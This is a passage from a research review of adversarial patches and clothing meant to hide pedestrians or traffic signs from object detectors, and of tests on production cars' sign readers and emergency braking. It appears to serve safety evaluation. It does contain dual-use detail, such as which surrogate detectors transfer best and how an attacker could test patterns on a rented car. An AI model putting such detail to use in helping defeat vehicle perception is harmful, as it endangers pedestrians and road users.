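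*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) presents TriPatch, a method that attacks a detector's scores, box positions and removal of duplicates together. The researchers made patches on eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tried each patch on all eight. They counted each detector's output on the unaltered photographs as 100%. With the patches, every detector's average precision fell to 44.25% or lower on INRIA and to 29.82% or lower on COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs.

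Those limits hold for every pair, but the individual entries are difficult to use because the table's heading puts the surrogates along the top, while the text puts the targets there. A patch made on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 1.15% on INRIA if the heading is right, or 44.25% if the text is. The text is more plausible, because it makes YOLOv2 the detector that every patch defeats and Faster R-CNN the hardest target, much as in *AdvSerial*. The paper also describes the attacks as generally more effective on INRIA, but average precision across its table is about 16% on INRIA and 10% on COCO, so the attacks were more effective on COCO.

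Zhu and colleagues (April 2026) optimised their main patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only its effect on SSD measures transfer. On COCO, SSD's mean average precision was lower with this patch than with a plain grey, white or noise patch. It was 32.08% with the optimised patch, 52.07% with the white patch and 56.19% with the noise patch. On PASCAL VOC, an older public set of photographs, it was 26.31% with the optimised patch and 43.84% to 49.30% with the controls.

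A single surrogate is enough to produce much of that effect. The researchers also tested a patch made with the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, using only YOLOv5. It lowered SSD to 37.47% on COCO and 28.84% on PASCAL VOC, and the new method lowered these scores by a further 5.4 and 2.5 points. The YOLOv5 patch also clearly transferred to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, which scored 33.57% on COCO, 12 to 19 points below the controls. These figures average over all classes, with a patch on every detected object, so they do not show how much of the loss concerns people.

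*AdvReal* (2025) reports the strongest physical transfer. Its printed clothing achieved a 70.13% black-box success rate against YOLOv12, compared with about 20% for the best-known older patterns. The comparison was uneven because the older patterns were made using YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, while *AdvReal* can also use YOLOv5 and a DETR-type surrogate. Part of its lead may therefore come from a newer surrogate rather than a better method.

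Some of the same researchers later tested an *AdvReal* pattern in the *AdvSerial* study, this time made on YOLOv2 and worn by rendered people. The smallest YOLOv12 model still detected 92.57% of them. *AdvReal* thus hid people from YOLOv12 about 70% of the time in the earlier study and about 7% in this one. Differences in the surrogate, viewing angle and distance may all have contributed. A transfer rate quoted for a method therefore needs to be accompanied by these conditions.

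### What became of the earlier patterns

Two papers from 2020 moved the attack from a cardboard square to clothing. Wu, Lim, Davis and Goldstein described an "invisibility cloak". Xu, Zhang and colleagues described an adversarial T-shirt. According to *AdvReal*, they filmed a person in a checkerboard shirt to learn how fabric distorts a printed pattern. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues published T-SEA, which became the usual benchmark for transfer from a single surrogate. It introduced the random disturbances that Cao and colleagues later adopted.

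Cao and colleagues put all of these through their own test. Each pattern below was optimised on YOLOv2.

| Pattern | Images with a hidden person, YOLOv2 | Images with a hidden person, Faster R-CNN | Average precision, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 16.42% | 23.07% | 82.50% |
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 21.86% | 31.56% | 74.70% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | 24.24% | 34.10% | 72.24% |
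| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 23.96% | 44.91% | 62.86% |
| T-SEA, 2023 | 67.18% | 26.03% | 53.39% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | 71.28% | 47.46% | 27.00% |

On unfamiliar photographs, the patterns from 2019 and 2020 barely beat a random patch, even against the detector they were made for. T-SEA was far stronger on YOLOv2, but on Faster R-CNN it hid a person in only three more images per hundred than a random patch did, so success against the detector a patch was made for evidently does not predict success against another.

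The patterns also rank differently in the last column. T-SEA lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision more than the 2020 T-shirt did, to 53.39% against 62.86%, but the T-shirt hid people completely in many more images. Much of T-SEA's effect on average precision therefore came from fragmented or badly placed boxes rather than from people the detector missed entirely.

### What makes transfer look stronger than it is

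Both the attack success rate and average precision usually count a detection as lost when its box overlaps the true one too little. In *AdvSerial*, plain white clothing counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 16.95% of images when the required overlap was 0.5, 42.29% when it was 0.7, and 98.86% when it was 0.9. The success rate of the optimised *AdvSerial* pattern rose only from 89.71% to 99.43% over the same range. A study that required a high overlap could therefore report a high success rate for a pattern that did almost nothing.

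**Counting images instead of people.** Cao and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because any box that touches the pedestrian defeats the attack. But they count a whole image as a success if even one person in it goes undetected. If an image showed five people, each with an independent 10% chance of going undetected, it would count as a success 41% of the time. The random patch shows this effect. On seven of the eight detectors, it scored higher by this measure than by the ordinary per-person success rate, even though their test for each person is stricter.

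TriPatch has no random or plain patch for comparison, so an unknown part of its reported drop comes from covering people up. The choice of control also matters. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN scored 46.95% with a grey patch and 52.53% with random noise. That gap is about as large as their method's advantage over the 2019 one.

Tests need to control for lighting as well as clothing. In simulated scenes viewed from a steep angle, *AdvSerial* reports that people in ordinary clothes went undetected 5.56% of the time in sunshine and 30.56% on a clear night. Its patterns raised the nighttime rate to between 54% and 79%, but nearly a third of the people would have been missed without them.

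**Shared training data.** *AdvSerial* and *AdvReal* state that all their detectors were pre-trained on COCO. If shared training data helps pedestrian patches transfer, as it did for the attacks on deepfake detectors, these results overstate transfer to a detector trained on a carmaker's own recordings.

Most of the teams also optimise their patches on INRIA photographs, and some then test on the same dataset. The 2019 patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 5.66% in the TriPatch paper's test on INRIA, but only to 76.33% in Cao and colleagues' test on eight other datasets, where it did hardly better than a random patch. The photographs may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests may also have differed in patch size and other settings. The nine datasets that Cao and colleagues use come from six sources, since KITTI, BDD and nuScenes each supply two.

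YOLOv2, an old model, appears in all these papers except Zhu and colleagues', and every kind of pattern defeats it. The newer YOLO models in *AdvSerial* are the smallest of their generation, and the YOLOv12 in *AdvReal* has the same listed computing load as the smallest version. Both papers suggest that larger models tend to resist attacks better, though neither tests the large versions. If that is right, the results overstate how well attacks transfer to a commercial system that runs a larger network.

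These papers report few physical trials. The abstract of *AdvSerial* gives a physical success rate of 74.8% on YOLOv5, or 392 of 525 images, but the team had made the pattern using YOLOv5, so this figure does not measure transfer. The TriPatch researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, and never stood more than 1.5 metres from the camera. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of their physical tests and describe the success rates as high, but give no figures.

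Cao and colleagues came closest to a driving test. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood still, facing the camera, with the patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper. YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 5 to 12 frames for three older patches. The long gap occurred over the last four metres, which the car took about two seconds to cover. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully control the weather, light and position between runs. Chance can also easily affect the longest gap in a recording, and repeated approaches would have shown how often such a gap occurs.

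In the same test, the researchers say they used all the detectors from their digital experiments, but the result they describe is for YOLOv4-tiny, one of the easier targets in their main table. The abstract of *AdvSerial* likewise gives the success rates against YOLOv2 and YOLOv5 but leaves out the 3.81% against Faster R-CNN. This is ordinary practice in a field where each paper has to show that its attack beats previous ones, but a reader who collects figures from abstracts will get those for the most vulnerable detectors.

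### What could hide transfer

Some features of these experiments understate how well an attack could transfer. Most of the patterns come from a single surrogate, and Cao and colleagues deliberately limit the attacker to one surrogate and low-resolution photographs. An attacker with more time could use several detectors and real driving footage. Averages also hide the pairs of detectors between which patches transfer well. In Cao and colleagues' main table, a patch made on SSD, a detector from 2016, hid someone from YOLOv3-tiny in 85.67% of images, and SSD was the best unseen surrogate for five of the seven other targets. An attacker who happened to choose SSD would have done much better than the average.

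The strict rule about touching boxes can also undercount successful attacks. In a crowded street, a box around one pedestrian may overlap another whom the detector has missed, and the attack on the second pedestrian then counts as a failure. A car that brakes for the detected pedestrian may well protect both, but not if they then walk in different directions.

*AdvSerial* and *AdvReal* both use a confidence threshold of 0.5, so their results could overstate or understate the attacks' effect on a car that uses a different one. With the printed *AdvSerial* clothing, YOLOv5's average score for a person fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. A car with a threshold of 0.3 would probably detect many of the people counted as hidden, while one with a threshold of 0.6 would miss more.

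A new detector's resistance to old patterns is also poor evidence that it is safe. *AdvSerial* tests one detector designed for driving, Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and successive frames to locate objects in three dimensions. Without any attack pattern, the detector missed 36.01% of people in a small sample of the nuScenes driving data. T-SEA and *AdvReal* patterns raised this to just 36.21%, while the *AdvSerial* pattern raised it to 65.84%.

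The 2020 T-shirt pattern reached 64.61%, almost as much, even though YOLOv12 had found 97.14% of the people wearing it, which suggested the pattern would do nothing. Average precision fell by only about five points with the T-shirt and eight with *AdvSerial*, so the two measures give different estimates of how serious the effect was, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

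## Traffic-sign attacks tried on production cars

All the transfer rates in the previous section are for open detectors. Testing whether a pattern also fools a production car requires printing it and driving the car past it. The largest published test of this kind appears to have used road signs rather than pedestrians.

People outside the car companies can test traffic-sign recognition fairly easily. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer a windscreen camera that reads signs. The car displays the signs it detects on its dashboard, so a passenger can see whether it detected a particular sign. The test also doesn't require anyone to stand in front of a moving car.

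Signs are also easier to attack than people, because they are rigid and vary less. If a hiding attack fails against a car's sign recognition, the same method would probably struggle against its pedestrian detection. Success on signs is weaker evidence about pedestrians, because a carmaker may well put more effort and sensors into detecting people.

### Successes on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, claimed the first success on a production system. They altered speed-limit signs so that a network would read the wrong speed. Their surrogates were classifiers, trained on public photographs of German signs, that assign a picture of a sign to one of eight speed limits. They could see only the car's final output and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, but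 they report that signs made this way consistently fooled a real car in drive-by tests. The attack makes a car misread a sign it has detected, so it is only indirect evidence about hiding attacks.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, came closer to the pedestrian case. Their method, which later papers call FTE, uses the detector YOLOv5 as its surrogate. They tested it on more than 100,000 frames of outdoor video and then on one new 2021-model car, whose make they don't give. They tried one attack to hide a sign from the car and another to make the car misread it, and they report that both worked.

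Wang and colleagues later confirmed with the team that each test on the car was a single attempt. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, since an attack with that rate would work on the first try one time in twenty. Their survey lists only one other earlier car test, an appearing attack on one Tesla model, published in 2024. It leaves out the Harman work, presumably because it covers only hiding and appearing attacks.

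### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether such successes hold across different cars. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but under an agreement with the makers the team does not reveal which, and this makes follow-up work harder. The team instead labels the cars C1 to C4. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both, which gives five pairs of car and sign.

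They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between open detectors in physical tests: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB, short for "Seeing isn't Believing" (Zhao and colleagues, 2019), and FTE. With each method they made one pattern on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and an American 25 mph sign. Each sign therefore had six attacked versions, which gives 30 combinations across the five pairs.

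The team ran the tests on the roof of a multi-storey car park, on sunny days between 1 and 4 pm. They placed the signs as US traffic law requires and started each drive from beyond the car's detection range for an ordinary sign, about 50 metres. They drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, and repeated each combination three times.

Each trial in this study was one complete drive past a sign. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needed to see a stop sign before passing it and a speed limit while passing it, which is when these cars show the new limit. The test measured system-level success only as far as the dashboard display and did not involve braking.

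| Car and sign | Drives in which the car displayed an unaltered sign | Attack combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three drives and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on C2, one using the RP2 pattern made on Faster R-CNN and the other using the SIB pattern made on YOLOv5.

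A pattern made on an open detector can completely defeat a production car's sign reader. At 5 mph, C2 took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and it never displayed the stop sign before passing it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because three successes in a row would occur less than 1% of the time if each drive had a one-in-five chance of success.

The effect also depended on the surrogate and the sign. On the same stop sign, the RP2 pattern made on YOLOv5 and the SIB pattern made on Faster R-CNN both failed, so changing the surrogate turned success into failure, and neither surrogate was better for both methods. None of the six attacked speed-limit signs fooled C2. FTE failed in all 30 drives across all four cars, although Jia and colleagues had reported success on the car they tested.

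Wang and colleagues offer some guesses about why C2's stop-sign detection was so vulnerable. The maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, been slow to adopt newer detector designs, or set the required accuracy separately for each type of sign. Nobody can check these explanations from outside the car.

An attacker who had the six stop-sign patterns but couldn't test them would have a one-in-three chance of picking one that worked on C2. By renting the same model for an afternoon, the attacker could find out which patterns worked and then use one that succeeded in every drive. The 6.67% average fairly describes an attacker's prospects without testing, but it badly understates what testing makes possible if the target is a car like C2.

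### How strong the evidence is

Three drives per combination is a small number. If a pattern's true success rate is p, the chance of three failures in a row is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. For example, a pattern that hides the sign in 60% of drives has a 6.4% chance of failing all three times. By the same reasoning, the true rate could be as low as 37% for each of the two combinations that succeeded in all three drives.

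The failures are more convincing taken together. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations had even a 10% chance of working on each drive, and the drives were independent, the chance of failure on all 84 drives would be about 1 in 7,000. A few of the 28 combinations may well work some of the time, but most probably don't.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22% for the success rate if the combinations were independent. They were not, because the test reused the same few patterns and the same four cars. At the level of cars, one of the four was vulnerable to at least one pattern, which gives an interval from under 1% to 81%. The test therefore gives almost no information about how many of the models on the road have a sign reader as vulnerable as C2's.

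Wang and colleagues report that their overall rate is statistically significant, with p below 0.02 in four tests. They do not state in their discussion what rate they compared it with, and the same lack of independence affects these tests. The 63% limit above was calculated from uniform results, so they are mistaken to argue that significance cannot be calculated for single combinations when results never vary, and that uniform results confirm the hypothesis anyway. They argue more convincingly that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, yet the outcome was the same in all three drives of every combination. That suggests the results are stable under the conditions on that road, though not necessarily under cloud or at night.

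The researchers say that making more drives would have been impractical. Someone has to drive past the sign, circle back to the start, and put up and take down each pattern by hand. Three drives for each of 14 signs (12 with patterns and two without) took more than two hours per car. They estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours. The light, which strongly affects these attacks, would change completely in that time. They also point out that earlier teams made only one attempt per test.

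This is a reasonable defence of the design, but the uncertainty remains. A single pattern would have to fail 29 times in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 10%. A team could run that many tests on a few chosen patterns over several sunny afternoons.

The low speed made the attack harder. Roads with stop signs usually have limits of 25 to 35 mph, and at those speeds a car covers 50 metres in three to five seconds instead of the 22 it took at the test speed. The detector has far fewer frames in which to find the sign, so some of the patterns that failed on the roof might work in traffic.

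The researchers put up their signs on a car-park roof for an afternoon. No map includes such signs, so any car that displayed one must have detected it with its camera. Some cars may combine the camera with a digital map, which could supply a speed limit even if the camera missed a sign, but map data cannot explain why these attacks failed.

**Frames and drives.** The contrast between 6.67% and 51.6% is less direct than it looks. The original papers mostly averaged success over frames of video, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. Three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so a pattern can do well by the first measure and still fail in every drive. The original papers also chose different target detectors. When Wang and colleagues tested all three attacks with stop signs on the same six open detectors, the ranking of the attacks reversed:

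| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Average over frames, six open detectors | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 39.1% | 2 of 30 |

From the same measurements, they calculate that a hiding attack would succeed in 12.6% of approaches to a car that memorises signs. This is within the interval of 1% to 22%, so the test on cars does not establish that carmakers' detectors resist transferred patterns better than open detectors do. The comparison is rough because the calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and would give a lower figure for 5 mph. Memory can't explain all the attacks' failures, since C1 displayed the stop sign despite all six patterns without having such memory. C2 missed the sign with two of the patterns even though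 it does memorise signs.

None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They then tested their versions with the original surrogates and distances and compared the success rates with the published ones. Their version of RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), FTE 98.7% (98.8%), and SIB 84.5% (60.5%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact reproduction is impossible without the code.

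These figures match well, but they only partly check the patterns used on the cars, because RP2's original surrogate was YOLOv2 and SIB's was YOLOv3, while the patterns on the roof came from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. FTE raises a more serious doubt. In another outdoor test by Wang and colleagues, their FTE copy hid the stop sign from its own surrogate, YOLOv5, in an average of only 47.5% of frames at distances of up to 30 metres, and in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car that used YOLOv5 would almost certainly have detected that sign as it drove past. FTE may therefore have failed on all four cars because the copy or the method was weak, as much as because the cars were resistant.

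Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divide the total sales of the five brands they list by 13.3 million, the largest number of cars sold that year that could have had a sign reader. But they tested only four of those brands. Without the fifth, the share calculated from their sales figures is between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they didn't test.

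The estimate also counts every model each brand sells, but the team tested only four cars, one from each brand. Other models may have different cameras or software.

### Fake signs on two more cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far more success with an appearing attack. Two of the researchers also worked on the 30-combination test. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but are detected as road signs. The surrogate is again YOLOv5.

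The researchers tested the posters on two production cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another, used for one of the cars, imitated a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car and off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. Between drives they moved the car away so that a sign stored in its memory could not affect the next drive. An observer in the back seat watched the car's displays and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared.

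It appeared in 97% of the drives. The team reports only this overall figure, which would fit, for example, one failure in 30 drives. Ten drives per scenario is clearly better than three, and chance does not plausibly explain a result this high. But the team does not describe any drives past an ordinary poster of similar shape and colour. If a car's sign reader mistakes many roughly sign-like objects for signs, it would also mistake these posters for signs, and optimising them on YOLOv5 would have added little.

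The posters look somewhat like signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The researchers also generated fake stop signs with different features removed. Images without the text fooled the detector 82% of the time but only 19% of people. Images without the sign's shape fooled the detector 62% of the time. The attack evidently relies partly on features of real stop signs, which any detector has to learn, whatever its training images.

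That may be why the posters transfer so well, although Ma and colleagues write that the reasons are still poorly understood. They compared DiffSign with SIB's appearing version by pasting both into 1,000 photographs or scenes. They also filmed the DiffSign poster outdoors, from straight ahead on a sunny day. The percentages are how often each detector reported a stop sign.

| Detector | SIB, pasted | DiffSign, pasted | DiffSign, outdoors |
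|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.6% (surrogate) | 92.8% | 94% |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9% | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5% | 82.2% (surrogate) | 92% (surrogate) |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0% | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN (two-stage) | 6.7% | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% | 99% |
| SSD | 1.8% | 81.8% | not reported |

SIB almost never worked on any detector except its own surrogate, while DiffSign often did better on other detectors than on YOLOv5. Success also depended on the test conditions. The fake stop sign fooled DETR in 42% of the pasted images but in 99% of the outdoor frames. In a wider set of outdoor tests, the fake stop sign's success rate was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the fake speed limit sign's rate stayed above 96% in both.

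Estimates for SIB also depend on who tests it and how. Its appearing version averages about 5% across the seven detectors in the table that were not its surrogate. Wang and colleagues measured 31.7% using their own copy of the attack and a different set of six detectors.

Ma and colleagues also tried to reproduce FTE, but decided they could not fairly compare its effectiveness because the original paper leaves out key settings. Two of them had worked on the reproduction that failed on all four cars, so the missing settings add to the doubt about how closely it matched the original.

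The 97% for fake signs and the 6.67% for hidden ones come from different methods, different sets of cars and mostly different signs, but the most important difference is probably the task. If a car keeps detected signs in memory, an appearing attack has to work only once during the approach, while a hiding attack has to keep working until the car has passed the sign. Neither group names its cars, so the two samples may overlap. A fake sign designed on an open detector fooled both of Ma and colleagues' cars, which is good evidence that transfer to production cars is not limited to one unusual model. The hidden-sign test is more relevant to patterns meant to make a car miss a pedestrian, and in that test only one car in four was fooled, on one of the two signs it was tested with.

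## What tests of pedestrian detection in production cars show

A limited search, mostly of research preprints, found no published test of a printed person-hiding pattern against a production car's own pedestrian detection or automatic braking. It therefore found no direct evidence on whether a pattern made to fool one pedestrian detector also fools a commercial system. Carmakers may have run such tests privately, and a wider search might find a published one. But researchers have tested production cars with projected images, coloured film and dummies in ordinary clothes, and some of the cars failed badly without any optimised pattern.

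A car can fail such a test for three reasons. The first is an ordinary perception gap, where the system misses a person without anyone trying to deceive it, such as someone in dark clothes on an unlit road. The second is a deliberate attack, where somebody chose the stimulus because it makes the system fail. An attacker can find such a stimulus by trial and error, without a surrogate detector. The third is transfer, where a pattern optimised on a surrogate fools the car more often than a similar unoptimised pattern.

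### Where recent clothing studies stop

Recent studies test garments on real people but not on production cars' own systems. *AdvTiles* (2026) tested camouflage clothing indoors and outdoors and reported success rates above 90% at most viewing angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes meant to fool detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The researchers filmed five volunteers with a phone and a thermal camera, then ran the images through the detectors.

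The slow drive by Cao and colleagues came closer to testing a production car. As a control, they used a blank sheet of paper, and the detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9. But the camera was a phone inside the car and the detector was an open one, so the test used the car only to move the camera.

Researchers cite cost and safety as reasons for not doing more tests on production cars. *ControlLoc* (2024), which attacks camera-based perception, used commercial vehicles only to collect data in a car park and studied the effect on driving in simulation. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put patterned T-shirts on simulated pedestrians, but to make the car detect a stop sign that wasn't there (an appearing attack). Cost and safety are real obstacles, but road-safety organisations regularly drive production cars at dummies on closed tracks, and those dummies could wear printed patterns.

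### Reflective strips and three cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has tested how automatic emergency braking responds to a pedestrian dummy in different clothes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing at night, at 40 km/h (25 mph). The dummy walked out from the near or the far side of the road, and the car would hit it unless it braked automatically. Every car had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar, but the paper doesn't specify which two.

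The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips were arranged in a way that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The researchers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. The cars used low beams, except in an extra set of runs with high beams and no road lighting, in which the dummy wore black clothes.

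Over 167 runs, the cars hit the dummy 59% of the time. The Mazda hit it in 88% of 59 runs and the Honda in 84% of 55, while the Subaru hit it once in 53. These rates reflect the mix of conditions that the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often the cars would hit people in normal night driving. They also count a gentle bump and a full-speed impact alike. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

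| Car and road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

In the extra runs with high beams, the Honda slowed by 40% on average and the Mazda by 68%. The Subaru stopped in time in every condition, except in one run with reflective strips at 10 lux, when it slowed by more than 80%.

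Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips. The Mazda's result is stronger evidence that the strips reduced braking, because the same car slowed by 30% to 84% for plain black clothes, while the Honda barely slowed for black clothes until the lighting reached 20 lux.

Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition once a car had clearly failed or succeeded twice in a row, so each figure in the table averages only about four runs, too few to explain oddities such as the Honda slowing more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. The zeros for the strips are more reliable because they come from about a dozen runs per car. If the runs were independent, a car that responded more than about 22% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of failing to respond twelve times in a row.

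The cause is unclear because braking results alone can't show whether the camera, the detector or a later step failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the body look like separate pieces instead of one human form. Radar was not enough to prevent the failure. Two of the three cars had it, so at least one of the two that failed with the strips did too.

This perception gap is serious because road workers wear similar strips, though usually on bright orange or yellow clothing. Nobody had optimised the outfit to evade detection, yet it defeated two makers' systems and hardly affected a third. A pattern that evaded one car's system would therefore be weak evidence that it could evade another's. The Honda had also earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier IIHS night test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, so a good result with one outfit does not guarantee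 a good result with another.

People who test automated driving systems in industry describe similar problems. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), they commented on a study that had optimised a T-shirt pattern in simulation. They found it highly relevant because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss all or part of a pedestrian, for example when the clothes blended into the background.

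### High-visibility clothing on four more cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, ran a second clothing test with different cars. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. The cars again travelled at 40 km/h while a robotic platform moved an adult dummy across their path at walking speed. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or an American road worker's fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. Each car made five runs per outfit by day and five at night, with low beams on an unlit track.

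| Car | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The four cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs with standard clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. But the Accord braked in three of its five night runs with standard clothes, and hit the dummy at full speed in all five with high-visibility clothes. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. If the clothing had made no difference, all three braking runs would still have been with standard clothes about one time in twelve. The evidence for a real effect is stronger because a different Honda, the CR-V,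 had also failed to respond to a dummy in a reflective jacket in the IIHS test.

In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in the same high-visibility clothes every time. The failure therefore probably depends on how the material looks in headlights on a dark road, so an evasion pattern that relies on printed colours might not have the same effect.

The Tesla's daytime results suggest that a car can detect something in its path and still not brake automatically. With the dummy in standard clothes, the car warned the driver in all five runs, so it had evidently detected something, but its automatic braking never came on. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h. In the other three runs, it stopped just short because the test driver had released the accelerator after the warning, as the procedure required, and the electric motor slowed the car.

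The tests also show that results quickly become outdated. In 2019, AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models at night, and the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs. Whether an attack pattern fools one model year may therefore not predict whether it fools the next.

### Projected people, coloured film and flashing lights

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X, and the car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. In another test, a stop sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. The team also tested the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device, but the false notifications they reported were about road signs, not people.

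These experiments show that appearing attacks, which make a system detect something that isn't there, can work on production systems. They are not evidence of transfer, because a projected person already has the features that any person detector learns to find, and the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model to produce one. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have registered a solid obstacle. Nassi and colleagues believe it probably braked anyway under a "better safe than sorry" policy. If detection by one sensor is enough to make a car brake, an attacker can stop it fairly easily with a fake person but will have more trouble hiding a real one.

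*The Translucent Patch* (2021) describes a test in which researchers stuck plain coloured film over a Tesla's camera lens. With red film, the car misclassified a stop sign, and with cyan film, it identified a red traffic light as green. This was also a deliberate attack that needed no surrogate model. The researchers then designed an optimised patch for the lens but evaluated it on object detection models, so the plain-film test does not show that the optimised patch would transfer to the car.

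*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Nassi's group, examined how flashing emergency lights affect the detection of the vehicle carrying them. The researchers recorded video with the cameras of seven commercial products: a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five cheaper driver-assistance devices. They ran the footage through four open detectors rather than the products' own software. In a clip from the Tesla's front camera, three of the detectors recognized a car with a confidence above 0.9 while its emergency lights were off. With the lights on, their scores fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4.

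The study tested commercial cameras but not the makers' detectors, so Feldman and colleagues caution that their findings may not explain real Tesla crashes. The results are evidence of an ordinary perception gap in open detectors, which an attacker could exploit with flashing lights. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told the team it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. This makes a similar gap in production cars plausible but doesn't show that it has the same cause.

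### What a direct test would probably find

None of these tests tried a pattern optimised on a surrogate model against a production system. The best evidence that such patterns transfer to several manufacturers' own software is still the traffic-sign test by Wang and colleagues.

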